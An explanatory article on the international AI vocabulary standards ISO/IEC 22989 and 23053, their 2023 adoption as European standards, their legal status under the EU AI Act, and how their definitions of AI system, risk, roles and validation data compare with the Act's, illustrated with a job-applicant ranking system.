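# ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 as European standards: a shared vocabulary for AI and its role under the EU AI Act

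## What did Europe adopt in 2023, and what legal effect does it have?

ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 are international standards on artificial intelligence, published in the summer of 2022. The first defines terms and explains concepts for AI in general, and the second gives a framework for describing AI systems that use machine learning. In June 2023 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted both, word for word, as EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023 and EN ISO/IEC 23053:2023. The EU was then still negotiating its AI Act, the regulation that now governs AI systems according to the risk they pose, and the two standards have since appeared on lists of standards for the Act. Whether they belong there depends on whether they are harmonised standards as well as European ones, because only a harmonised standard can help a company show that it complies with the Act.

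### The committees, and why they adopt each other's texts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write standards through committees of experts from their national member bodies. ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 were written by SC 42, the AI subcommittee of their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1. CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) do the same work for Europe. According to the European Commission, they set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Danish Standards runs its secretariat. CEN-CENELEC asks JTC 21 to find and adopt suitable international standards from bodies such as SC 42, and to produce European standards that meet European needs and support EU law.

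Adoption is mostly a way to save time. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (March 2022) estimates that a European standard takes about three to five years to develop. On the timetable then expected, the draft AI Act called for standards by the end of 2024. The committee therefore planned to mirror the work of ISO and IEC wherever it sensibly could, and to write "homegrown" standards only where nobody else was writing them. CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024), a set of conference slides, lists adopting or adapting from ISO/IEC as the first way to build harmonised standards in two years instead of three to five.

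According to the business plan, standards from different organisations do not all use the same basic AI terminology, so discrepancies may occur between them. This is a further reason to adopt an existing vocabulary, since a second, European glossary would have added to the problem.

This adoption route is well established. Under the Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN, European standards can refer to international ones or adopt them in full, and the Frankfurt Agreement sets similar terms for IEC and CENELEC. A European committee can submit a finished ISO text to its members for public comment and a formal vote, or it can hand its own project to ISO for the international committee to draft.

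### What happened in June 2023

CEN and CENELEC add little to a text they adopt this way beyond a short European foreword, which sets out its legal effect. The foreword for ISO/IEC 22989 appears in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* (2023), a seller's preview of the Slovenian edition. CEN approved the text as a European standard on 26 June 2023, and an endorsement notice records that CEN-CENELEC approved it "without any modification". The national members had until December 2023 to give it the status of a national standard, by publishing an identical text or by endorsing it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

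Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23053 on the same day and on the same terms. Its foreword, in Danish Standards' *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* (2023), also names JTC 21 as the committee that took over the text. The table of contents for the European part of that document lists only the foreword. That part has no European definitions and no annex linking any clause to an EU law.

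National bodies then adopted the standards on different dates. The Estonian edition of ISO/IEC 22989 took effect on 17 July 2023 and the Slovenian edition is dated 1 November, while Denmark issued ISO/IEC 23053 on 23 November. The national editions differ only in their covers and, in some countries, their language. The official versions are in English, French and German, and a translation that a member makes and notifies to CEN-CENELEC has the same status.

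The first legal effect of the adoption is on national standards bodies. Every CEN and CENELEC member must publish a European standard (EN) as a national standard and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. In its business plan, JTC 21 presented this as the system's main attraction, because the European market gets one standard instead of 34 conflicting ones. The obligation also applies outside the EU, since seven of the 34 countries listed in the two forewords are not member states: Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. Britain left the EU, but its standards body, BSI, stayed in CEN and CENELEC and still publishes their standards with the prefix "BS EN".

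Companies have no such duty. They may use the definitions in ISO/IEC 22989, write them into contracts, or ignore them, without penalty under either the adoption or the AI Act.

### From European standard to presumption of conformity

A standard acquires force under EU product law by a longer process, which starts when the Commission sends the European standards bodies a standardisation request. This is a formal order that sets out which standards the Commission wants in support of a law and what they must contain. A European standard that the bodies adopt in response, for the application of EU harmonisation legislation, is a harmonised standard. The Commission then checks it against the law. If the result is positive, the Commission adopts a decision to cite the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as it explained in a reply published by the European Ombudsman.

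Under *Article 40* of the AI Act, a cited harmonised standard creates a presumption of conformity. Authorities must presume that a high-risk AI system (one used in hiring or law enforcement, for example) meets the Act's requirements if it conforms with the standard, "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The provider (the company that places the system on the market under its own name) can comply another way. According to the European Commission, using the standard shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to disprove conformity.

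Most European standards (ENs) have no role in legislation. In its business plan, JTC 21 put the total at more than 24,000 and the harmonised share at around a quarter.

The Commission sent its first standardisation request for the AI Act, M/593, in May 2023, about five weeks before CEN approved the two adoptions. Two years later, it replaced M/593 with M/613, set out in *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Both requests cover the same ten areas, which include risk management, data quality, human oversight and conformity assessment, but not terminology.

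The clearest comparison is with EN 18286, a quality management standard that JTC 21 wrote for the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives the dates of the standard's last two steps.

| Step | Who acts | ISO/IEC 22989 and 23053 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | ISO and IEC | mid-2022 | none; the text is European |
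| European standard | CEN and CENELEC | 26 June 2023 | 12 July 2026 |
| Harmonised standard, answering a Commission request | CEN and CENELEC | no | yes |
| Citation in the Official Journal, with presumption of conformity | Commission | no | 14 October 2026 |

The catalogue of EVS, the Estonian standards body, reflects the same split. Each page has a field for related EU legislation. EVS's *Information technology* (2023), the page for EN ISO/IEC 22989, lists "None", while its *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the page for EN 18286, lists the AI Act. These entries have no legal force, but they agree with the official record. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, counts one harmonised standard published for the Act, the one on quality management, with the rest still under development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma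 armonizada* (2026), a Spanish engineering site's report of the Commission's announcement, also calls EN 18286 the first. It could not have been the first if the Commission had already cited either of the 2023 adoptions.

Even professionals can treat the last steps as one. *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, a press release from the British standards body BSI dated 23 July 2026, described EN 18286 as already "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act". The standard provided no such presumption until the Commission cited it twelve weeks later.

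CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines for the requested standards, April and August 2025. This delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI" of 8 July 2026, which postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reported that the Commission also proposed changes in October 2026 to speed up European standardisation in general.

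### Will the Commission ever cite them?

*Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) examines what the Act would mean for manufacturers who use deep learning to inspect medical devices such as stents and pacemakers. It lists ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 first among the published standards that "are expected to be harmonised with the AI Act". Both texts have applied as national standards in 34 countries since 2023, so they are already harmonised in an everyday sense. But they have not been harmonised in the sense that matters to a manufacturer, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will be, at least as they stand.

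The main obstacle is that, under the 2025 request, a harmonised standard must give technical specifications for the Act's requirements and include an annex, Annex Z, that matches its clauses to those requirements. A list of definitions has little to put in such an annex, because using a term like "agent" correctly does not satisfy, for example, the Act's rules on human oversight. Each harmonised standard must also refer to the request, and the foreword to EN ISO/IEC 23053 mentions none, though the first request had been issued a month earlier. JTC 21's managers seem to have taken the same view, since their 2024 slides list the two standards among the ISO/IEC adoptions and include only homegrown work in a separate list headed "in support of the AI Act".

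ISO/IEC 42001, which is also on the medical-device list, is the international standard for AI management systems. The European Commission judged that its goals and definitions did not match the quality management system the Act requires, and asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, although the Commission had found it unsuitable as a harmonised one, and the Estonian edition took effect in April 2026. The adoption of ISO/IEC 22989 and ISO/IEC 23053 is therefore not evidence that the Commission approved of their content.

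In its 2025 request, however, the Commission asked for supporting specifications on terminology where the harmonised standards need them. It wanted all the standards to use a common set of terms, built on international standards as far as the Act's own definitions and purposes allow. ISO/IEC 22989 is an obvious candidate, but a supporting specification need not itself be a harmonised standard. JTC 21 is also drafting a technical report with an overview of key terms for the Act's standards. According to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, that report "will not lead to presumption of conformity". Since a glossary written for the Act will not give that presumption, ISO/IEC 22989, a general vocabulary from 2022, is unlikely to give it either.

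The two standards could still acquire legal weight indirectly through a normative reference, a citation that makes some or all of another document's content a requirement of the standard that cites it. If a harmonised standard cited ISO/IEC 22989 in this way for its terms, a provider would have to read the harmonised standard using those definitions, which would help determine whether its system conformed. The Commission's 2025 request limits this practice. Normative references must be clear and specific, and standards writers should avoid chains in which one cited standard cites another. A clause that only refers to another standard may not claim to cover the legal requirements dealt with there. Harmonised standards should not be based on international standards unless these are compatible with the Act, which the Commission interprets as including consistency with the Act's definitions.

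## What do the two standards define?

ISO/IEC 22989, which a harmonised standard could cite for its terms, is about 60 pages long. The first 16 pages define terms, and the next 40 explain the ideas behind them. ISO/IEC 23053 is 36 pages long and describes how the parts of a machine learning system fit together. Neither standard sets a level of performance that a product must reach.

ISO sells most of its standards, but according to AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 22989:2022* (2022), anyone can read this one for free. The national editions still cost money. Standards Australia sells an identical text, *AS ISO/IEC 22989:2023* (2023), for 239.76 Australian dollars.

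### How ISO/IEC 22989 is built

Clause 3 sorts the terms into seven groups: AI, data, machine learning, neural networks, trustworthiness, natural language processing and computer vision. Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*, a compliance vendor's summary, counts more than 110 concepts in total. Clause 5 explains the main ideas at greater length, including agents, knowledge, autonomy and stakeholder roles. Clause 6 covers the life cycle of an AI system, and clause 7 describes the steps from data through prediction and decision to action. The remaining clauses cover the surrounding technology, the fields of AI and three sample applications (fraud detection, automated vehicles and predictive maintenance).

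Each definition in clause 3 is a phrase that can replace the term in a sentence. When a definition uses another defined term, it includes that term's entry number. For example, ISO/IEC (2022) defines an AI agent as an "automated" entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals. The number after "automated" refers to a separate entry, which defines a system as automated if it works without human intervention under specified conditions.

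Some of the definitions are narrower than everyday usage. "Artificial intelligence" means only the field of research and development, so a product that a company buys is called an "AI system". "Knowledge" is information organised for use towards a goal, and according to a note, the word does not imply understanding.

The definitions in the trustworthiness group are looser. Holistic AI quotes the definition of trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way", and of robustness as the ability of a system to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". No real system does that without limit, so an engineer testing for robustness would first have to decide which circumstances count and how much loss of performance is acceptable. A definition cannot settle either point.

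### From model to prediction

The machine learning terms depend on one another more closely. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public draft of the quality management standard EN 18286, reproduces five of them with their examples.

The broadest term is "model", a physical, mathematical or other logical representation of something, such as a process or a set of data. A scale model of a bridge would qualify. A machine learning model is a mathematical construct that generates an inference or a prediction from input data. A machine learning algorithm determines the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, from data according to given criteria. Training means applying that algorithm to training data to set or improve the parameters.

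The standard illustrates this with a straight line:

y = θ0 + θ1x

Here x is the input and y the output. The parameters are the intercept θ0, which is the value of y when x is zero, and the weight θ1, which sets how much y changes with x. Before training, neither has a useful value. The algorithm in the example is linear regression, which usually looks for the line with the smallest total squared error. After training, the model can be:

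y = 3 + 7x

The standard gives no data for this result, but three invented pairs reproduce it. If the training data pair x = 1 with y = 10, x = 2 with y = 17 and x = 3 with y = 24, linear regression returns an intercept of 3 and a weight of 7, and the line passes through all three points. For a new input of x = 4, the model produces 31. More data could change the intercept and weight, and the same algorithm would then produce a different model.

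That 31 is a prediction, which the standard defines as the "primary output" of an AI system given input data or information. A prediction does not have to be about the future. The standard's notes include translating a text, creating a synthetic image and diagnosing a past power failure as examples.

The term "inference" comes from an older, general vocabulary of information technology, which defined it as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". SC 42 kept that wording but added models, features and raw data as possible premises. In the example, the premises are the trained model and the input 4, and the conclusion is 31. "Inference" can refer to either the calculation or its result.

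These definitions are partly circular, because the algorithm entry refers to the model and a note under the model refers back to training and the algorithm. A newcomer may do better to start with ISO's *Machine learning (ML)*, a plain-language page that calls the model "an end product" and the algorithm the technique used to train it.

### Life cycle, automation and roles

ISO/IEC 22989 divides the life of an AI system into eight stages:

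1. inception
2. design and development
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. continuous validation
7. re-evaluation
8. retirement

The later stages matter more for AI than for most software because an AI system can get worse without anyone changing it, when the world no longer resembles its training data. Some systems also keep training incrementally while they operate, which the standard calls continuous learning. *MQG4AI Towards Responsible High-risk AI* (2025), which proposes a template for recording design decisions, notes that a later standard, ISO/IEC 5338, also applies continuous validation to systems that do not learn in operation. Re-evaluation can lead to a new round of planning, and retirement includes replacing a model with a more advanced one.

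The MQG4AI template divides the life cycle differently. It separates design from development, adds a stage for data and treats retirement as part of maintenance. The data stage fills a gap, since none of the eight ISO stages has data in its name, though ISO/IEC 23053 covers data work in its pipeline.

The standard also grades systems by how much they do without outside help. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of risks from general-purpose AI, lists six levels from clause 5.13:

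| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No automation | The operator controls the system fully |
| Assistance | The system helps an operator |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but an external agent stays in control |
| Conditional automation | The system performs a specific job for a sustained time, and an external agent stands ready to take over |
| High automation | The system does some of its job with no outside help |
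| Full automation | The system can do all of its job with no outside help |

The "external agent" does not have to be a person. According to the risk catalogue, the degree of supervision does not depend on who or what supervises, so a simple rule-based program could be the supervisor. A low level in this table therefore does not prove that a human is supervising the system.

The standard places autonomy above full automation. A system is autonomous only if it can change its own goal or intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. A delivery robot that completes every trip alone is fully automated, and it would become autonomous only if it could decide to stop delivering parcels and do something else. Hardly anyone who writes about autonomous systems follows so strict a definition. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) assigns autonomy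 in this sense to "the domain of science fiction" and uses "full autonomy" to mean what the standard calls full automation. EU machinery law, as quoted in bidt's *autonomous systems*, calls mobile machinery autonomous if it has a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent interaction.

The stakeholder roles come in six groups. The descriptions in the table draw on a short summary by URM Consulting, a compliance consultancy.

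| Role | What it does | Sub-roles |
|---|---|---|
| AI provider | Offers products or services that use AI systems | Platform provider; service or product provider |
| AI producer | Designs, develops, tests and deploys AI systems | AI developer |
| AI customer | Uses an AI product or service | AI user |
| AI partner | Performs specific tasks connected with the system | System integrator, data provider, auditor, evaluator |
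| AI subject | Feels the effects of the system | Data subject; other subjects |
| Relevant authorities | Set policy and regulate | Policy makers, regulators |

One organisation can hold several roles at once. The AI Act also has a "provider", with a different meaning.

### The ISO/IEC 23053 framework

ISO/IEC 23053 takes this vocabulary as given. Its only normative reference is to ISO/IEC 22989, which has none of its own. According to the contents list in the edition from Danish Standards, the framework describes a machine learning system through four components:

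- **Task**: the kind of problem to solve. The standard has clauses on regression (estimating a number), classification (assigning a category), clustering (finding groups), anomaly detection and dimensionality reduction (describing data with fewer variables), plus a clause for other tasks.
- **Model**: the mathematical construct that training produces.
- **Data**: what developers use to train and test the model, and what the model processes in use.
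- **Tools**: the means of building the model, which include data preparation, algorithms, optimisation methods and the metrics that measure results.

A separate clause describes approaches to learning. In supervised learning, for instance, each training example comes with the right answer, and in reinforcement learning the system improves by maximising a reward.

The machine learning pipeline in ISO/IEC 23053 has six steps, in this order: data acquisition, data preparation, modelling, verification and validation, model deployment, and operation. It covers less than the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989 because it has no step for deciding whether to build the system or for shutting it down.

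### One system through both standards

Consider software that ranks job applicants. A company builds it from 10,000 past applications and sells it to an employer.

The **task** is ranking. ISO/IEC 22989 lists ranking as an example of a task, but ISO/IEC 23053 has no separate clause for it. The company can instead treat the problem as regression by scoring every applicant and sorting the scores. The **model** is then a function that turns the contents of an application into a number, like the straight line above but with many inputs. The **tools** include the program that extracts work histories from CVs, the training algorithm and a metric for comparing the ranking with past results.

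In the company's data, each past application is a sample, and its label might be whether a recruiter invited that person to an interview. The company divides the applications into training data, validation data for comparing candidate models, and test data for assessing the final one. Test data must not overlap with the other two sets. If someone applied twice with the same CV, the two applications could easily end up in different sets, and the test would then partly measure what the model has memorised. Applications that arrive after the launch are production data.

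The standard calls the value of a label "ground truth" and warns in a note that it may not match the real world. For example, if recruiters used to overlook good candidates from certain schools, the ground truth contains their mistakes. A model could reproduce it perfectly and pass every test but still rank people badly.

The pipeline steps fit into the life cycle roughly as follows:

| Life-cycle stage (ISO/IEC 22989) | Pipeline step (ISO/IEC 23053) | In the ranking system |
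|---|---|---|
| Inception | No separate step | The company decides what the ranking is for and which jobs it covers |
| Design and development | Data acquisition, data preparation, modelling | It collects past applications, checks them for gaps and bias, and trains several models |
| Verification and validation | Verification and validation | It measures the chosen model on the test data and checks that the ranking suits its purpose |
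| Deployment | Model deployment | It installs the model in the employer's recruitment software |
| Operation and monitoring | Operation | The software scores new applicants, and staff watch for faults |
| Continuous validation | Operation | The company compares new rankings with later interview results |
| Re-evaluation | No separate step | The employer asks whether the system still suits its vacancies |
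| Retirement | No separate step | The company withdraws or replaces the system |

The score is the prediction, choosing whom to invite is a decision, and sending the invitation is an action. The level of automation depends on how many of these the software performs. If a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking as advice, this is assistance. If the software rejects the lowest-ranked applicants by itself and the recruiter controls the rest, this is partial automation. Software that handled the whole process up to the invitation would be fully automated, even with the same model, so a description of the model alone leaves out much of what matters to an applicant.

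The software company is both AI producer and AI provider. The employer is the AI customer, and its recruiters are AI users. The applicants and the people whose old applications were used as training data are AI subjects. If those old applications came from the employer's own files, the employer is also a data provider.

### What the 2022 texts lack

A company building this software today might skip most of the data work and instead give another firm's large language model instructions that describe the vacancy and ask for a ranking. The 2022 vocabulary covers part of this, since the language model is a machine learning model and its ranking is a prediction. But it has no entry for a prompt (the instructions) or a foundation model (a general model that other companies adapt).

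The general definitions have aged better than the lists of techniques. ISO/IEC 22989 describes feed-forward, recurrent and convolutional neural networks but has no clause on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The standard came out in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT. ISO/IEC 23053, published a month earlier, includes self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data by, for example, predicting hidden parts of a text. ISO/IEC 22989 omits this from its list of approaches.

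SC 42 is filling these gaps by amending both standards to cover generative AI. The draft amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 that ISO/IEC (2025) put to a vote adds 17 entries, including generative AI system, foundation model, large language model, transformer, token and prompt. New explanatory clauses cover generative AI and retrieval-augmented generation, a technique that gives a language model relevant documents along with the question. The draft also describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values and expectations.

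The draft still needed work at that point. It defined a token as a unit that a model "treats as semantically meaningful", although language models routinely split words into fragments that mean nothing alone. A note on foundation models also gave the wrong number for self-supervised learning, referring readers to the entry for large language models.

According to CEN-CENELEC's project record *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023/prA1*, work on a European version of this amendment was approved on 4 May 2024. The international and European votes on both amendments ran in parallel and closed on 17 November 2025. In April 2026, a catalogue entry for the ISO/IEC (2025) draft listed it as unpublished, with a publication date of 17 March 2027. The five-page draft for ISO/IEC 23053, also from ISO/IEC (2025), had the same status and date in June. If that date holds, the official terms for generative AI will be published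 more than four years after ChatGPT's release.

Once the larger amendment is published, it will also directly affect ISO/IEC 23053, which cites ISO/IEC 22989 without a date. An undated reference always means the latest edition, including any amendments.

ISO has meanwhile reissued the 2022 text. DIN Media's catalogue entry, *EN ISO/IEC 22989:2023-06* (2023), mentions a "corrected version 2025-12" but does not list the corrections. They are unlikely to include the generative AI terms, which were still going through the amendment process. Anyone copying a definition from the original printing should still check it against the corrected one.

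Plans for AI agents are less clear. The 2022 definition of an agent is broad enough to cover a thermostat, which senses the temperature and acts to reach a target. Nannini and colleagues use the word for systems that break a goal into steps and carry them out using outside software, with little human involvement. Their recruitment example screens CVs, ranks candidates, books interviews through a calendar and drafts rejection emails. The ISO definition would also cover this agent, but it does not mention planning or tool use, which set the agent apart from a thermostat. SC 42 registered a second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 on 26 October 2025, which could improve the definition. However, DIN's project page, *ISO/IEC 22989 AMD 2*, gives no subject for the amendment, so it does not show that new terms for agents are planned.

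## Where do their definitions differ from those of the AI Act?

A company that must comply with the AI Act has to use the definitions in Article 3 of the Act. These differ most from the ISO definitions on risk. The two definitions of an AI system cover mostly the same products but differ on simple software. The roles match in an ordinary sale but differ when a customer commissions, rebrands or repurposes a system. The definitions of validation data are nearly the same.

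When the European Union amended Article 3 in July 2026, it rewrote the definition of a safety component and added definitions for two classes of smaller company, but it did not change the definitions in this table.

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | Clause 3.1.4: an engineered system that generates outputs for human-defined objectives | Article 3(1): a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, for explicit or implicit objectives |
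| Risk | Clause 3.5.11: the effect of uncertainty on objectives | Article 3(2): the probability of harm combined with its severity |
| Roles | Clauses 5.19.2 to 5.19.4: AI provider, AI producer, AI customer (with AI user as a sub-role) | Article 3(3) and 3(4): provider, deployer |
| Validation data | Clause 3.2.15: data for comparing candidate models | Article 3(30): data for evaluating a trained system and tuning its settings |

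### AI system

The two definitions differ largely because of when they were written. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that works towards "a given set of human-defined objectives". The Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the Act, and SC 42 used it in ISO/IEC 22989 a year later. The Commission also attached a list of techniques that counted as AI, including ordinary statistical methods.

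Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both dropped the list. The Council wanted to limit the definition to machine learning and to systems that reason from logic or encoded knowledge. Parliament replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives". Fernández-Llorca, Gómez and colleagues (2024) compare the three institutions' versions in *An interdisciplinary account of the terminological choices by EU policymakers ahead of the final agreement on the AI Act*, because, they argue, such a law only works if engineers and lawyers can both understand its terms.

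The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023. Under the new wording, an AI system's objectives can be explicit or implicit, and the system "infers" how to generate outputs. EU lawmakers reached their deal on the Act a month later and adopted this wording almost unchanged. SC 42 has not adopted it, and its draft amendment on generative AI, in the preview from iTeh Standards, does not change the definition of an AI system.

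The word "infers" in the Act's definition makes the biggest practical difference. Suppose an employer's software rejects every applicant without a driving licence. The software is an engineered system that produces decisions for an objective someone chose, so it fits the wording of clause 3.1.4. A note to the clause mentions AI techniques, but only as something the system "can use". Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. An employer that used the ISO definition to list its AI systems would therefore probably list too many, which would waste time but not break the law.

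The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system quote the ISO/IEC 22989 definition of inference, but only to say that the Act's concept does not contradict it. Their explanation comes from recital 12, under which inference covers both producing an output and deriving a model from data. In the straight-line example from ISO/IEC 22989, calculating 31 from the finished model is inference under both texts. The Act also counts finding the 3 and the 7 as inference, and the guidelines emphasise this building phase most.

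The same guidelines cast doubt on that example because they place some uses of linear and logistic regression outside the Act's definition, as basic data processing. A company that ranks job applicants with a regression model would be unwise to rely on that exclusion. Its model learns from past data how to rank people, which is close to how recital 12 describes machine learning, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

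The word "autonomy" could lead to a much more serious mistake than an overlong list. Article 3(1) covers systems designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as some independence from human involvement. ISO/IEC's note on the same point refers to levels of automation instead, because ISO/IEC 22989 defines an autonomous system as one that can change its own goal. An engineer who applied that meaning to the Act could wrongly conclude that a ranking system with a fixed goal falls outside the law.

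The change from human-defined to implicit objectives matters less for now. The ranking company may want to find good employees while its model learns to imitate past recruiters. The first objective is human-defined, so the product is still an AI system under ISO/IEC 22989. The Act's wording avoids an argument about which objective counts.

### Risk

ISO/IEC 22989 uses ISO's general definition of risk, from the risk management standard ISO 31000. ERA's *Risk*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, reproduces the definition with its notes. One note defines an effect as a deviation from what was expected, whether positive or negative, whereas the Act's definition of risk covers only harm.

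Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications for ten jobs, and its software wrongly ranks all forty applicants with a career break near the bottom. The employer still hires ten good people, so the effect on its hiring objective is close to zero. A careful manager might also consider the possibility of a lawsuit, but a lawsuit is less likely if the applicants never learn why they failed. Under Article 3(2), the risk depends on how likely such an error is and how badly it hurts the forty applicants, whether or not they find out.

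An organisation can still take the forty people into account under the ISO definition. InterPARES Trust, an archives research project that collects definitions, quotes a note from an earlier ISO vocabulary under which objectives can include health and safety goals. An employer could therefore adopt "no applicant loses out because of a career break" as an objective, and its ISO risk analysis would then cover them. Another note in the railway glossary describes risk as a combination of consequences and likelihood, which is almost the same form as the Act's definition. The Act, however, sets the interests that a provider must protect, rather than letting the organisation choose its own objectives.

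This is also an old dispute within ISO. Its guide for writing safety standards, ISO/IEC Guide 51, defines risk in almost the same words as the Act, and so does ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. *Managing risk for medical devices* (2025), an article by the clinical research company ICON, reports that the management boards of ISO and IEC tried in 2021 to make every sector use the ISO 31000 definitions, and that the medical device sector objected. SC 42 also chose the ISO 31000 definition. The Act treats AI as a product that can hurt people, so its definition comes from the safety tradition.

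### Roles

The table below shows how the two schemes classify the participants in the applicant-ranking system. It adds two companies to the simplest version of the example, a contractor that trains the model and a supplier whose language model the software uses.

| Who | ISO/IEC 22989 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Software company that builds and sells the system | AI producer and AI provider | Provider |
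| Contractor that trains the model for it | AI producer (developer) | Third-party supplier, with no defined role |
| Supplier of the language model | AI producer, and AI provider if it sells access | Provider of a general-purpose AI model |
| Employer | AI customer | Deployer |
| Recruiters | AI users | No separate role, since they act under the employer's authority |
| Applicants | AI subjects | "Affected persons", which the Act does not define |

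The ISO roles depend on what an organisation does, while the Act's provider role depends on whose name is on the system. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. Advisera's *AI roles according to ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act*, a compliance vendor's guide, calls the Act's provider similar to the ISO one but more precise. This is true of the software company in the first row but misleading for an employer that wants its own system.

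If the employer pays a contractor to build the ranking software and runs it in-house under the employer's own name, it is still a customer in ISO terms. Under the Act it is both provider and deployer, because it has had the system developed and put it into service. As provider, it must arrange the conformity assessment, keep the technical documentation and run a quality management system. An employer that thought of itself only as an "AI customer" might miss all these duties.

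The role of provider can also move after a sale. Under Article 25, a recruitment platform that puts its own brand on the finished system becomes its provider, and the original company stops being the provider of that system. An employer can also become a provider if it uses a general chatbot not intended for hiring to rank applicants. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Union's regulation of July 2026, then requires the original company to give the new provider the technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original company clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. ISO/IEC 22989 has no equivalent transfer, so the original company and the platform are both AI providers, and the employer is still a customer.

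"User" is also a confusing term. Pivot Point Security (2025), a consultancy, presents "AI user" as another name for "AI customer", although in the ranking example the customer is the employer and the users are its recruiters. Early drafts of the Act used "user" for what the final text calls a deployer. Readers of commentary from before 2024 should check which meaning the writer intended, because the Act puts the deployer's duties on the employer, not on each recruiter.

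### Validation data

The definitions of validation data differ mainly in emphasis. In ISO/IEC 22989, developers use validation data to compare candidate models, and a note adds that they can also use it to tune settings. Article 3(30) of the Act first mentions evaluating a trained system and then tuning its "non-learnable parameters", which are settings that training does not adjust, such as the number of layers in a neural network. It also includes the aim of preventing underfitting (learning too little from the training data) and overfitting (memorising it).

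The AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989 both allow cross-validation. The ranking company could set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 past applications for testing and divide the other 9,000 into five blocks of 1,800. It would then train the model five times, each time on four blocks, and validate it on the remaining one. Article 3(31) of the Act permits this because a validation data set can be part of the training data set, with a fixed or variable split. ISO/IEC 22989 describes the technique in a note.

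ISO/IEC 22989 defines test data more usefully than the Act. It rules out any overlap with the training and validation sets, which an engineer can check directly, while the Act calls for an "independent evaluation" without explaining what makes it independent. But only the Act attaches duties to these terms. Under Article 10, the training, validation and testing data sets of a high-risk system must all meet the article's quality criteria.

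"Validation" also has another meaning, and readers are more likely to confuse it with the first than to confuse the two texts with each other. In CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), the public draft of EN 18286, validating a system means confirming that it meets requirements adequate for its intended purpose. According to a note in the draft, this has no direct connection with validation datasets. In this sense, the ranking company would normally validate its product with test data.

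### Can a company follow ISO and still miss what the law protects?

The main objection to using ISO vocabulary for the Act is that it could lead a company to work carefully on the wrong problem. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, makes this case. It finds that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It describes "fundamental differences" between managing these two kinds of risk and says that standards for the Act should address risks to individuals. It also says that ISO/IEC work on risk management takes a very different approach from the Act in both its aims and its definitions.

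ISO's wording supports the JRC. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), an analysis of the draft Act's Article 9, quotes ISO 31000's definition of risk management as coordinated activities "to direct and control an organisation with regard to risk". Because this definition is about controlling the organisation, the employer with 1,000 applicants could follow ISO 31000 faultlessly and still conclude that the forty missing candidates are a minor matter.

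The JRC does not reject all of ISO's work. It thinks a forthcoming ISO/IEC taxonomy of AI transparency could be a solid foundation if it covers what the Act requires, including risks to individuals and society. The JRC's criticism is of standards for managing risk, data and organisations. A glossary does much less of the harm the JRC describes, because defining a term such as "neural network" does not lead anyone to mistreat an applicant.

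Supporters of the ISO vocabulary can reply that the law's definitions prevail in any case, because a standard cannot amend a regulation. A company that used the wrong definition of risk could not defend itself by saying it had copied the definition from ISO. There is a precedent in medical devices. According to ICON, the Commission once insisted in a dispute over ISO 14971 that only the wording of the EU directive mattered. The impasse lasted until a new regulation replaced the directive. By then, national standards bodies had successfully lobbied for the new law to reflect the standard's principles.

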